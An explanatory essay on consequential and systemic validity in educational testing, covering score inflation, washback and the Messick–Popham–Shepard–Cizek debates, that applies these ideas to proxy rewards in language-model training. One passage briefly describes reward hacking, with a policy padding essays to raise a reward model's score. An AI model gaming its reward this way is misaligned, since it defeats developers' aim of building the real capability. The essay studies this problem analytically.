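# Judging tests by what they teach: consequential and systemic validity, and the choice of training proxies for AI

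## What it means to judge a test by its effects

From the 1980s, some writers in educational measurement, the field that studies how to build tests and interpret their scores, argued that tests should be judged by their effects on teaching and learning as well as by the accuracy of their scores. The terms "consequential validity" and "systemic validity" come from that argument. The same question has since come up in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models on tasks that a program can score, in the hope of improving work that no program can score.

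Suppose a school system wants to know how well its pupils write. Marking essays is slow and expensive, so it gives pupils multiple-choice grammar questions that ask them to pick the correct version of a sentence from four. For some years nothing depends on the results. A researcher compares the scores with the same pupils' essay marks and finds that pupils who do well on the grammar questions mostly write well too. Then the ministry begins to publish each school's average and to threaten the schools at the bottom. Teachers set fewer essays and drill grammar questions, and the scores go up. The researcher's comparison was sound when she made it, but it leaves open whether the test is still a good one now that teaching has changed.

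Something close to this invented case has happened. According to *Testing for Language Teachers*, by Hughes and Hughes, the organisation behind TOEFL, the English test that most non-native speakers take when they apply to North American universities, tested writing by multiple choice for many years. It held that nobody could mark compositions from hundreds of thousands of candidates, and that the marks would be unreliable anyway. In 1986 it nevertheless added a thirty-minute writing task. Hughes and Hughes attribute the change mainly to pressure from English teachers, who wanted candidates to have a reason to practise writing. (Hughes and Hughes want teachers to lobby testers, so they are not neutral about what lobbying achieved.) Both sides could have been right, because the teachers' argument was about what candidates would do before the test and the organisation's old defence was about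 the marks.

### The terms, applied to the writing test

A construct is the skill or trait that a test's makers want it to measure, here the ability to write. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on testing in American schools, contrasts narrow constructs such as adding two-digit numbers with broad ones such as algebra. Writing is a broad construct, and any short test leaves much of it out.

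Validity is how far evidence and argument support an interpretation or use of test scores. (Some authors restrict the word to interpretation.) On this definition, nobody can validate a test once and for all. People might use the same grammar score to show that a pupil knows standard grammar, that she writes well, or that her school teaches writing better than it did last year, and each claim needs its own evidence. The researcher in the example had evidence for the claim about writing well but none for the claim about the school's improvement, which the ministry began to rely on.

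Test questions come in two broad types. Pupils answer a selected-response item by choosing among given options, as in the grammar test, and a constructed-response item by producing something, such as an essay. Selected-response items suit a large system because they are cheap to mark and markers cannot disagree about them.

A score can mismeasure a construct in two standard ways. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits important parts of the construct. For example, the grammar test leaves out finding something to say, putting it in order and revising a bad draft. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct. A pupil who is good at eliminating implausible options will outscore an equally good writer who is not. Anxiety about an unfamiliar format can also lower a score, so the National Research Council does not condemn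 all test preparation. Some practice with the format may correct scores that were too low.

Despite these faults, the grammar scores predicted essay quality to some extent, probably because pupils who read and write a lot also pick up grammar. Linn, Baker and Dunbar, in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, describe grammar questions as measures of enabling skills, and so as partial indicators of the ability to write. In an earlier, single-author edition of *Testing for Language Teachers*, Hughes (2003) granted that multiple choice might give an approximate measure of writing, but no more. That may be enough for a ministry that wants a rough picture and won't take drastic action based on it.

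A high-stakes test is one whose results have serious consequences for the people who take it or for their teachers. High stakes produce washback (also called "backwash"), which is what teachers and learners do because of a test that they would not otherwise do. For example, it is washback when a teacher replaces the weekly essay with grammar drills because of a test, but not when a teacher who always drilled grammar continues to do so. Washback can also be beneficial, as when a new essay exam leads a teacher to assign more essays.

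Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, distinguish two kinds of test preparation that can make scores misleading. Reallocation moves teaching time to the parts of a subject that appear on the test. The teacher who drops essays for grammar is reallocating. Her pupils may learn grammar, but their scores will mislead anyone who treats them as a measure of writing. Coaching focuses on details of the test that are irrelevant to the skill. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts mathematics test whose author noticed that questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. In the writing example, a coach might notice that the correct sentence is usually the shortest of the four and teach pupils to choose it. Their scores would then overstate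 even their grammar.

Either kind of preparation can cause score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the skill they represent. Koretz and Béguin treat the score *S* as a function of many elements of performance, *p*ᵢ, and define the test weight of each element as the partial derivative ∂*S*/∂*p*ᵢ, which is how much the score changes per small change in performance on that element. An element's inference weight is its importance to the skill people infer from the score, though Koretz and Béguin concede that these weights are usually vague and hard to formalize. In the grammar test, building an argument has a large inference weight but a test weight of zero, while spotting the shortest option has a positive test weight but an inference weight of zero. A teacher under pressure has reason to teach according to the test weights.

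When stakes are low, the mismatch does little harm, because pupils who are good at some parts of a skill tend to be good at the rest, so a test of a few parts can stand for the whole. When stakes are high, the tested parts can improve without the others. Suppose that before the stakes rose, pupils who scored 60 on the grammar test wrote essays worth 5 marks out of 10 on average, and pupils who scored 80 wrote essays worth 7. After two years of drill, the average pupil's score has risen from 60 to 80. If the old relation still held, the average essay would now earn 7. But if pupils have learned little except how to find errors in other people's sentences, it still earns 5, and the whole 20-point gain is inflation when interpreted as a gain in writing.

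There is an awkward detail here. If every school drilled equally hard, the pupils who lead on grammar items are still mostly the pupils who write best, and the correlation between grammar scores and essay marks may be as high as ever. A researcher who repeated the original comparison would find nothing wrong. She would have to set this year's essays beside essays from before the stakes rose. So a correlation between test and skill, even a fresh one, is weak evidence about what a gain in scores means. (If some schools drilled and others did not, the ranking of schools goes wrong as well, and then she might notice.)

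Researchers usually check for score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same skill with no stakes attached, to see whether it shows the same gains as the first. The school system could have a sample of pupils write essays each year and attach no consequence to the marks. In the United States, researchers have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of achievement that teachers rarely prepare pupils for. Koretz and Béguin list several weaknesses of the method. For instance, two tests seldom cover exactly the same material, and pupils who know that a test does not count may not try. A constant lack of effort matters less when comparing trends, because it lowers every year's results alike. Audits rely on the idea that skill should carry over to tasks nobody rehearsed. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz borrowed a phrase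 from Audrey Qualls to say that pupils with real gains can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". For a writer, these might be a new topic or a reader who does not share her assumptions.

### Three questions about one test

Disagreements about a test like this one often come from running three questions together:

- Does the score measure the skill now?
- Does it go on measuring the skill once people work for it?
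- Does working for it build the skill?

Each of these questions needs different evidence. We can check whether the score measures writing now by comparing grammar scores with essay marks from the same pupils in the same year. The invented test roughly passed that check before the stakes rose. We can check whether the score survives pressure by comparing gains on the test with gains on audit essays, and in the example the test fails. Whether working for the score builds the skill is harder to establish, because the comparison is with what pupils would have learned without the test. Audit essays might improve because of a new textbook. They might also stay level in years when they would have got worse without the test, in which case the test did some good that doesn't show up in the trend.

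Whether a test's scores are accurate and whether preparing for it teaches pupils anything are separate questions, and most combinations of answers are possible. If no amount of preparation changes pupils' scores, the scores stay accurate under any pressure, but every hour spent preparing is wasted. Pupils who prepare for an essay examination by writing an essay a week may gain three marks out of ten, one because they write better and two because they have learned the examiners' tastes. Those two marks are inflation, so the score has become a worse measure even though the pupils' writing has improved. TOEFL's old defence therefore looks reasonable. A single thirty-minute composition can be a noisy measure, because it samples one topic on one day and two markers may disagree about it, but a candidate who wants to do well on it has to practise writing.

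The school system may need to do more than switch to essays. Linn and colleagues warned that a direct test of writing could lead schools to spend great amounts of time teaching pupils to write short compositions to a formula that earns high marks within a twenty-minute limit. Pupils would then practise writing but might learn mostly the formula. Finding out how much writing skill they gain requires evidence about the pupils, because inspecting the test paper can't show it.

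Consequential validity is common shorthand for counting the effects of using a test as evidence about its validity. It covers both of the questions about people working for the score, and other effects too. The National Research Council includes intended and unintended consequences, over the short and long term, among them unfair use of scores and harm to teaching. Specialists dispute whether all of this belongs under the word "validity". Systemic validity is narrower. *A systems approach to educational testing* (Frederiksen and Collins, 1989) uses the term for a test's tendency to induce teaching and learning that develop the skill it measures. This is the question of whether working for the score builds the skill. Ordinary comparisons with essay marks can show whether the score measures the skill now, without either concept. The grammar test could do well on those comparisons and still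 have almost no systemic validity.

### Training a model on what a program can check

A language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After a model has learned from a large body of existing text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

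People cannot supply rewards at the pace of training. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company Baidu, Zhang, Ding and colleagues had their models write 16 answers to each of 512 prompts in every round, more than 8,000 answers before the next round could begin. One solution is a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs, usually from human preferences. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns to imitate their choices, and its scores serve as the reward.

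In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers choose tasks whose answers a program can check, and the reward is the result of that check rather than an imitation of human taste. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the model outputs reasoning *z* and a final answer *y*, and a verifier *F*(*y*, *y*\*) returns 1 if *y* agrees with the stored answer *y*\* and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average of *F* over many problems. Since *F* does not depend on *z*, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it was careful or lucky.

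An essay has no reference answer *y*\* to match it against, since two excellent essays on the same question may not share a sentence, and no short program can tell whether an argument is sound. Such work is common. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which writing makes up about a quarter of users' messages and about 40 per cent of those related to work. A reward model can score an essay, but it is expensive to train and invites reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the people whose choices trained the reward model tended to prefer longer answers, the policy may learn to pad its essays.

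Developers therefore look for checkable substitutes. Zhang and colleagues took prompts that already had two answers, one marked better in the source data and one marked worse, put the answers in random order, and had the policy say which was better by giving a letter, A or B, that a program can check. This turned a writing exercise into a selected-response item about writing, and a developer who trains on it is in much the same position as the school system with its grammar questions.

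The target capability is what a developer wants a model to be able to do, such as writing a sound report, and it corresponds to the construct in testing. A training proxy is a task or reward used in training in place of the target capability because it can be scored. The A-or-B question and the score from a reward model are both training proxies. All three questions about the grammar test also apply to a proxy. A model's success at picking the better essay may correlate with its ability to write one before any training on the proxy, but not afterwards. Whether practice at picking makes the model a better writer is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to a developer who wants a model that writes well.

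The parallel between schools and AI training is limited, because a school responds to a test through people with aims of their own. Some teachers keep setting essays because they think writing matters, regardless of what the ministry publishes. Others cheat, and pupils get bored or take an interest in something the test leaves out. In training, the algorithm adjusts the model directly towards whatever earns reward, and it doesn't protect abilities that earn none unless the developer adds something for that purpose. A flaw in a proxy that a conscientious teacher would have ignored can therefore shape the model's behaviour quickly and thoroughly. However, developers can run a comparison that ministries can't, since the same children can't go through school twice. A developer can train one copy of a model on the proxy and another copy on something else, then have both write essays.

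## The case for counting a test's effects

Norman Frederiksen made an early version of the argument in *The Real Test Bias* (1981), a report for Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs TOEFL. When officials hold schools accountable for results, schools come under pressure to raise their scores on whatever test the officials use. That test is usually multiple-choice because multiple choice is cheap, and in Frederiksen's judgement this had virtually driven out tests that ask for constructed responses. Schools then have little reason to teach what the remaining tests leave out. The bias in the report's title is this bias against teaching whatever the tests do not measure. Unlike "test bias" in the usual sense of unfairness to some group of test takers, it can affect every pupil, including those who score well.

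The studies he drew on found that question format matters for complex tasks involving problem solving but makes little difference in tests of basic skills, and he did not claim otherwise. This is plausible. A pupil who can subtract fractions will get the answer with or without four options below the question, but one who has to work out why a crop failed must first think of possible causes, and a list of four removes that step. So the complaint applies to only part of the curriculum. The findings also concern what the two formats measure, and it would take evidence from classrooms to show whether teachers respond by teaching less problem solving.

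He suggested more tentatively that conventional formats appear to favour the teaching of "crystallized intelligence", the knowledge and procedures a person has already learned, and to discourage teaching that might develop "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about new problems. The harm depends on whether such teaching works, since pupils would lose little fluid intelligence if schools dropped lessons that could not have raised it. Frederiksen (1984) made his case in an *American Psychologist* article also called *The Real Test Bias*. Linn and colleagues later cited the article for the criticism that standardized tests overemphasise facts and the application of set procedures to tidy problems without a context.

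Frederiksen suggested that schools might justify a more expensive test by using it in instruction, to give pupils practice and feedback. If an essay costs $5 to mark and a grammar test costs 10 cents, testing 100,000 pupils costs $500,000 with the essay and $10,000 with the grammar test. A ministry that only wants a rough ranking would be foolish to pay for the essay. But if the essay replaces one that teachers would have set and marked anyway, schools were already spending much of that $500,000 on teaching. This works only if the feedback reaches the pupils. If the essay goes to a marking centre in May and only a score comes back in August, pupils get practice but little feedback.

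### Messick's two grounds for justifying a test

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who also worked at ETS, spent much of his career on questions such as whether harm to teaching is a fault in the test or only a drawback of using it. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he distinguished whether a test is an adequate measure from whether it is appropriate to use for a given purpose. Scientific evidence, which he called the evidential basis of testing, settles whether a test is adequate. Whether a use is appropriate is an ethical question, and settling it requires weighing the likely social consequences, which he called the consequential basis. A test can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a perfectly accurate measure of family wealth would be an indefensible way to allot school places.

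In 1989 he arranged these ideas in a matrix of four cells, which he explained again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The rows are the two grounds of justification, and the columns are the two things people do with scores. He uses "construct validity" to mean the evidence and reasoning that support an interpretation of a score. The questions below apply the matrix to the grammar test that a ministry uses to judge schools' teaching of writing.

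| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity: do grammar scores reflect the ability to write? | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility: do the scores bear on how well a school teaches, and are they worth what they cost? |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus value implications: what does it imply to call the score "writing"? | All of these, plus social consequences: what happens to lessons, pupils and schools once the ministry publishes the averages? |

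Construct validity appears in every cell because nobody can weigh the effects of using a score without knowing what the score means. The least obvious cell covers value implications. If a ministry calls a grammar score "writing", it implies that good writing is mainly correct grammar, and a school that accepts the label may change its teaching even if nobody threatens it. Messick conceded that the cells overlap, since social consequences are a kind of evidence and interpreting a score is a way of using it.

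Evidence about how a test is used can count against that use even when the scores are accurate. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), gives the example of school readiness tests, which American schools used to decide which children should spend an extra year in kindergarten. To justify this, a school needs evidence that these children learn more, or are better adjusted, than they would be without the extra year. Shepard found that schools widely used the tests without any such evidence. The studies that did compare children found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. A more accurate test would not help much, because the problem is what schools do with the result. Shepard traces this demand for evidence to a 1971 chapter by the psychologist Lee Cronbach, so at least part of the case for looking at effects is older than the matrix.

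Messick also distinguished six aspects of construct validity, which he offered as criteria for any educational or psychological measure. For an essay examination they come to roughly these questions:

- Content: do the tasks cover the parts of writing that matter?
- Substantive: do pupils plan and argue when they sit the examination, or do they recite something they have learned?
- Structural: does the way the marks add up fit the way writing works, or can good spelling make up for having no argument?
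- Generalizability: would the same pupils do as well on another topic, on another day or with another marker?
- External: do the scores go with other signs of writing ability, and not with things that should be separate, such as neat handwriting?
- Consequential: what follows from interpreting and using the scores, whether anyone intended it or not, in the short and the long term?

Washback can change the answers to all of these questions. Researchers might ask pupils to think aloud during the examination and find that they plan and argue. Two years later, with school budgets depending on the results, many pupils might arrive with a memorised essay and bend it to fit the topic. The examination paper has not changed, but the earlier finding no longer describes what pupils do. Messick's account allows for this because he treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, and scores depend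 on the people who respond and their circumstances as well as on the questions. He therefore sees validation as a continuing process. Effects on teaching matter to his account both because they are consequences that someone has to weigh and because they can alter what the score measures.

Messick objected to treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, although people now use the phrase for his position. He argued that the values at stake in a test's outcomes both come from what the scores mean and contribute to that meaning, so appraising the consequences is part of construct validity.

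### Which bad effects count against a test

Messick thought harm from a test's use counted against its validity only when it came from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance, the two standard ways in which a score can mismeasure a construct. If the harm came from an accurate description of people, he regarded it as a problem of social policy.

Suppose pupils from one district do badly in a writing examination and lose university places. If they write badly because their schools taught them badly, the examination has picked up a real difference. The schools ought to improve, and perhaps universities ought to choose students differently, but the scores mean what people take them to mean. If instead the topic was skiing holidays and few of these pupils have ever seen a ski slope, their scores are too low as measures of writing, and the lost places count against the test.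 Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant difficulty. He also describes construct-irrelevant easiness, as when some candidates have met the material before and score too high. The lost places would also count against the test if the examiners had set only literary essays and these pupils were good at reports and arguments, because the test would have left out something the pupils could do.

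The 1995 article mostly concerns people who receive low scores, but Messick's distinction also applies to teaching, and *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (Messick, 1996) addresses washback directly. When teachers stop setting essays because a grammar test contains none, the cause is construct underrepresentation. When they teach pupils to pick the shortest option, they are exploiting construct-irrelevant variance. But a school might also cut music to make time for an excellent writing examination. Its writing scores would still be accurate, and nobody would read them as a measure of music. By Messick's rule, the loss of music would not make the test less valid, though it may be a good reason to stop using the test in that way. This is slightly at odds with his broader statements that validity includes all the actual and potential consequences of using a score.

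Applying the rule means making a causal claim, which can be hard to support. A ministry whose test contains no essays may find essays disappearing from classrooms, but this doesn't show that the test is to blame. Teachers may have given up essays because their classes grew. It would help to know whether essays also disappeared from schools where the test results had no consequences, and whether teachers kept up other time-consuming marking.

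Claims that a test has good effects also need evidence. Advocates of performance assessment, in which pupils do a task such as writing an essay or running an experiment, recommended it largely because they expected it to improve teaching. Messick replied that anyone who recommends a test for its benefits should gather evidence that the benefits occur.

### Systemic validity as an aim of design

In 1989, John Frederiksen and Allan Collins wanted principles for designing tests that schools could work towards without harm, whereas Messick's framework helps people judge an existing or proposed test. (John Frederiksen and Norman Frederiksen are different people, but the literature often gives only the surname.) Frederiksen and Collins describe education as a dynamic system that adapts to the characteristics of whatever measure people use to judge its results. If schools will adapt anyway, the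 designer's job is to find a test to which they will naturally adapt in desirable ways.

Their definition of a systemically valid test covers changes in students' learning strategies as well as in curriculum and instruction. A pupil who stops memorising model answers and starts writing drafts has adapted to the test, even if her teacher changes nothing. Both kinds of change must foster the cognitive traits that the test is designed to measure. *Validating Assessment for Learning* (2009) compares this approach with Messick's and describes it as making a valid activity of "teaching to the test", a phrase most people use as a reproach.

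By this definition, the evidence for systemic validity would be that the skill improves after the test has been in use for a time. Testers can run a trial before anything depends on the scores to check whether markers agree or whether scores correlate with other measures. But such a trial can't show how schools will adapt to the test, so a new test can at most have a promising design. Even later, rising scores on the test itself won't prove that the skill has improved, because score inflation would raise them too.

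The design therefore has to rest on reasons for expecting schools to adapt well. Frederiksen and Collins analyse two characteristics of tests that affect this, one of which is whether assessment is direct or indirect. Direct assessment looks at a performance of the skill itself, while indirect assessment infers the skill from something that usually accompanies it, as a grammar test does for writing. The advice to prefer direct assessment predates 1989. Linn and colleagues quote E. F. Lindquist, who told test constructors in 1951 that questions should require people to do the same things, however complex, that they must do in the situations the test stands for. Systemic validity adds a reason based on the test's effect on teaching, which is also why English teachers wanted a composition in TOEFL. In Koretz and Béguin's terms, direct assessment will give a test weight above zero to more of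 the elements with a large inference weight.

The other characteristic is how much judgement scoring requires. More direct tests tend to require more, which brings back the disagreement between markers that was half of TOEFL's old case for multiple choice. Frederiksen and Collins's proposed design includes a way to teach the people who use the test how to assess. This should make markers more consistent, and much of the learning might also happen as people are taught to assess.

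### A persuasive letter as a test

Their scheme also includes scope, which is how much of the skill the test covers, and transparency, which is how well people understand what scorers will judge them on. A designer might apply the scheme to a writing task in which a school system gives pupils a page of facts about a playing field that the town council wants to turn into a car park, and asks them to write to the council for or against the plan.

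The task is direct because pupils have to find reasons and put them in order. Its scope is poor for a test of writing in general, since it leaves out stories, explanations, summaries and any serious revision. The designer could add those tasks and let pupils return to a draft on a second day. That takes time, but if only whole-school results are needed, the designer can give different tasks to different pupils. A school's average then covers all four kinds of writing, although no child has done more than one or two. Linn and colleagues recommend this method, which testers call matrix sampling, because people's performance varies so much from task to task. They cite a study of hands-on science in which students tested the absorbency of paper towels and observed how sowbugs (woodlice) react to light and damp. The students' performance depended heavily on which task they had.

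Linn and colleagues also report that, in studies of writing assessment, the choice of task tends to cause more variation in scores than the choice of marker. Even when two markers agree perfectly about a single letter, the mark can therefore be a poor guide to how well a pupil writes. This matters when the system decides whether to pay for a second marking of the same piece or for the marking of a second piece. Let *T* be the variance in a pupil's marks that comes from the task she happens to get, and *M* the variance that comes from the marker. If she writes *n* pieces and *k* different markers score each one, the error variance of her average mark is about *T*/*n* + *M*/(*nk*), assuming that these errors are independent. If *T* is 4 and *M* is 1, one letter with one marker gives an error variance of 5. Adding a second marker for the same letter reduces it only to 4.5, while adding a second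 piece of writing, marked once, reduces it to 2.5.

The scorers need criteria. Linn and colleagues describe a history assessment whose designers found theirs by comparing essays by working historians with essays by teachers and students. The historians built their essays on a premise and brought in knowledge from outside the documents, so the designers made these features the criteria. A designer could do the same with letters by people who persuade for a living. Suppose the comparison yields four criteria: a clear request, evidence for each reason, an answer to the strongest objection, and an order that a stranger can follow. To make the test transparent, the school system publishes the criteria along with old letters, the marks they received and the markers' reasons.

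Teachers and pupils can then learn to score. A pupil might give full marks for evidence to a letter full of traffic figures, then find that the published mark is half that because none of the figures supports the reason it stands next to. To understand the lower mark, she has to think about what makes something evidence for a claim, and she can apply that to her own letter. The answer key to a grammar test would have shown her only which options were correct. If classes write and discuss such letters all year, the marking also provides the practice and feedback that Norman Frederiksen hoped would justify the cost of better tests.

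The design also has a weakness, because pupils can write to a published criterion. Once they know that markers look for an answer to an objection, some will learn to write "Some people may disagree" and follow it with an objection that nobody holds. Markers could refuse to reward this, but then they have to judge whether an objection is strong, and they will disagree about that more often than about whether one is present. So transparency may help both pupils who want to write better and those who only want the marks. The proportion of each will presumably depend on the consequences of the result.

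### Effects that designers only presume

Linn and colleagues (1991) were sympathetic to this movement and asked for evidence. They proposed eight criteria for judging assessments, starting with consequences. The others are fairness, transfer and generalizability, cognitive complexity, content quality, content coverage, meaningfulness, and cost and efficiency. They point out that people value directness and transparency for their presumed effects on teaching and learning, not for their own sake, so someone has to check that those effects occur and that no bad ones come with them. Their warning about essays written to a twenty-minute formula concerned a direct test. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, made a similar argument and called authenticity and directness "promissory validity claims". To call a test authentic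 is to promise that it omits little that matters, and to call it direct is to promise that irrelevant factors have little effect on its scores.

In a mathematics question from California, James knows that half the students from his school get into the nearby public university and half get into the local private college. He adds these up to 100 per cent and concludes that one or the other will surely take him. The question asks pupils to explain why he may be wrong, with a diagram if possible. His reasoning fails because some students may get into both. If 30 out of 100 students have both offers, then 20 have an offer only from the university, 20 have one only from the college, and 30 have none. Pupils can show this with two overlapping circles. A commentary published with the question in 1990 argued that such questions should not be directly teachable, but that teaching for them would result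 in good instruction.

Linn and colleagues doubted that the form of a question could guarantee reasoning. If questions of this type became a standard part of a test that held teachers accountable, teachers could hand out highly rated answers for pupils to memorise. A pupil who has learned to draw the two circles and write "some students may get into both" would earn good marks but might understand very little. A teacher could check by changing the problem, for example by asking what share of students, at a minimum, must have both offers if the university accepts 70 per cent and the college 60 per cent. (The answer is 30 per cent, because the two figures add up to 130 per cent.) Whether an open question calls for reasoning depends partly on whether the pupil has seen it before, so an unchanged question can lose its value as a test of reasoning.

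Linn and colleagues feared the formula essay and the memorised explanation, but they also report a case that had already happened. They took it from a paper by Collins, Hawkins and Frederiksen (1990), and it came originally from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld. A geometry teacher in New York had won recognition for superior teaching because his students did so well on the Regents examination, a state test. They did well because he had them memorise the twelve proofs that might appear on it. The examination was direct, since students had to produce proofs, but Linn and colleagues argue that its narrow coverage made the scores misleading and distorted the teaching. The case also suggests a limit to transparency, since telling students how scorers judge a proof is different from letting them know in advance which proofs to expect. Because this is a third-hand report of one classroom,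 it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

The geometry case is also a problem for Norman Frederiksen's argument. If schools neglect what a test leaves out, an examination with a few long tasks may do more damage than a multiple-choice paper that touches on fifty topics in an hour. Linn and colleagues acknowledge that traditional tests may have the advantage in breadth of coverage. A designer who wants both breadth and depth has to either pay for many tasks or spread them over many pupils and give up precise scores for each pupil.

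The figures already available on fairness did not show that replacing multiple choice with real performances narrows the differences between racial groups. In the 1988 National Assessment of Educational Progress, the gaps between the average scores of White and Black students in reading, tested mainly by multiple choice, were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.67 standard deviations in grades 4, 8 and 12. In writing, tested with essays, the gaps were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62. When California added a performance section to its bar examination in 1984, the difference in passing rates between White and minority candidates did not shrink. These comparisons measure who scores well and don't show what any of the tests taught. They are still a reason for caution about the other benefits that people expected from performance assessment, because this possible benefit had been checked and did not appear.

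To judge a test's effects on teaching, Linn and colleagues wanted evidence about how teachers and students spend their time and think about the goals of education. They had similar questions even about portfolios, which are collections of a student's work and seem very different from drilling for a test. In one Iowa school district, teachers and students chose the pieces for portfolios together. Linn and colleagues wanted to know how much of the school year went into perfecting those pieces, and whether students did a narrower range of work as a result.

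## Whether effects belong to validity at all

By the mid-1990s, few specialists denied that someone should check how a test affects teaching. They disagreed about whether doing so was part of validating the test or a judgment about policy. In 1997, the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* printed articles by two critics of Messick's view, James Popham and William Mehrens, and two defenders, Lorrie Shepard and Robert Linn.

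In a subtitle, Popham called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. He took validity to be the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. Suppose a test correctly shows that a class can't do fractions, and the headteacher responds by cancelling the class's science lessons for a term. The decision may be foolish, but the inference about fractions is still accurate. Popham wanted testers to look into such effects, but he thought that calling them validity would muddle an idea that teachers and officials already found hard.

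Mehrens used the example of a man with a high reading for PSA, a blood protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. Whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps him. According to *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, Mehrens made the same point about a doctor who takes a patient's temperature and then has to decide what to do.

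A comparison with medicine can also support studying a test's effects. Cook and Lineberry (2016), in *Consequences Validity Evidence*, compare educational tests to mammograms and treat both as interventions. Giving a test, interpreting it and acting on the result all affect people, so someone should find out whether the benefits outweigh the costs and harms. Mehrens could agree with all of this and still leave effects out of his definition of validity. Doctors use different terms for the accuracy of a scan and the benefits of screening, and they still run trials to measure those benefits.

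The medical comparison fails because patients don't practise for a blood test. Suppose men with high PSA readings lost their jobs, and a drug that lowered PSA without affecting cancer became popular. Doctors would then have to reconsider what a low reading meant. Pupils and teachers under pressure are often in the same position as those men, so the "treatment" can change what the next measurement means.

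### A test has a purpose

Shepard replied in 1997 that people validate a test for a use. She restated the case in 2016, starting from how designers work. A test that decides who enters a course has to be most precise near the pass mark, while a test that compares countries needs content that is fair to several curricula. A mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof may suit a class in Colorado but would be unfair in a comparison with Florida. If the intended use shapes the design, she argued, it makes little sense to ignore that use when judging whether the design worked.

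Popham could answer that each use in these examples requires a different inference, and that he can ask whether each inference is accurate without looking at any effects. Shepard therefore needs the further premise that a use has aims. When a district buys a test to help teachers catch problems early, the claim that it will do so is part of the case for the test. Shepard does not count a test's price, or whether a district can afford the computers, as part of its validity, but she does count it if pupils write badly on the test because they don't know the software.

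Linn's argument was more practical. He predicted that testers would give effects a lower priority if they were no longer part of validity. The record since 1997 gives this prediction little support, because testers have rarely studied effects even while the official definition included them.

### Validity as cause and effect

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much narrower definition. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. These two conditions are sufficient, so the good or harm a test does is not part of the definition.

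Under this definition, a high correlation is not enough to make a test valid. Grammar scores may correlate with essay quality only because pupils who read a lot become good at both. In that case writing ability doesn't cause the scores, so the grammar test isn't a valid measure of writing. A ministry would then have been wrong to rely on the correlation even before it raised the stakes.

Shepard objects that the definition fails when scores have several causes. Her example is an intelligence test whose scores depend on intelligence and also on the chance to practise similar questions beforehand. The same problem arises with writing. Suppose that a pupil's score on some writing test is

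*S* = 10*W* + 5*D* + error,

where *W* is writing ability and *D* is the amount of drill. Four extra units of drill raise the average score by 20 points without any change in writing. Yet *W* still causes differences in *S*, so on a literal reading the test is as valid as before. Borsboom and colleagues accept this kind of result. They say openly that a claim of validity, in their sense, does not promise reliability, accurate prediction or freedom from bias, and they suggest a term such as "overall quality" for the larger judgement. So their definition leaves the question about the 20 points to be answered under another name.

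Even so, their definition shows why some effects bear on validity in the narrowest sense. If coaching leads every pupil to reproduce a memorised essay, differences in marks may come from differences in memory rather than in writing ability. A classroom study that found this would be evidence against the test as a measure of writing, but a study that found more anxiety or fewer music lessons would not.

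### Separating meaning from use

The journal *Assessment in Education* returned to the dispute in a 2016 special issue. In one of its papers, *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argued for separating the inquiry into what scores mean, which he calls validation, from the inquiry into whether people should use them for a particular purpose, which he calls justification.

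Cizek's example is an American school-leaving test in biology. Strong evidence that the test matches the curriculum supports the claim that high scorers know biology, but it doesn't show that a state should refuse a diploma to everyone who fails. If the requirement keeps more students in school, that is a reason to keep it, but not evidence that the test matches the curriculum. Good evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other, so Cizek concludes that nobody can combine the two into the single judgement Messick wanted, and he says nobody ever has.

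Cizek wants testers to justify the use of a test as rigorously as they study what its scores mean. Justification covers effects, costs, alternatives to testing and fairness, and he recommends borrowing methods for it from programme evaluation, the field that assesses whether public programmes work. He puts validation first, since it would be reckless to base a decision on scores that nobody understands.

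Cizek accepts that the effects of a test can revise its meaning in one way, which he illustrates with a story from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line placed very close to them. The women did better because their arms were shorter on average and the men were cramped. The men's higher failure rate showed that the test of "packing speed" was partly a test of arm length. Cizek considers such cases rare. That may be right for most tests, but when teachers are under pressure to raise scores, coaching can produce the same kind of problem year after year.

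Shepard replied in the same issue that even Cizek's evidence about meaning depends on use. To check whether a test matches the curriculum, a tester has to know which curriculum to compare it with. If the state has just adopted new standards, a test of districts' progress should match the new standards, while a test for awarding diplomas should match what the students were taught. She also noticed that one of Cizek's questions about meaning, whether college entrance scores measure "high school preparation for success in college", already includes the use. If high scorers often needed remedial writing courses, that would count against both the scores' intended meaning and their use.

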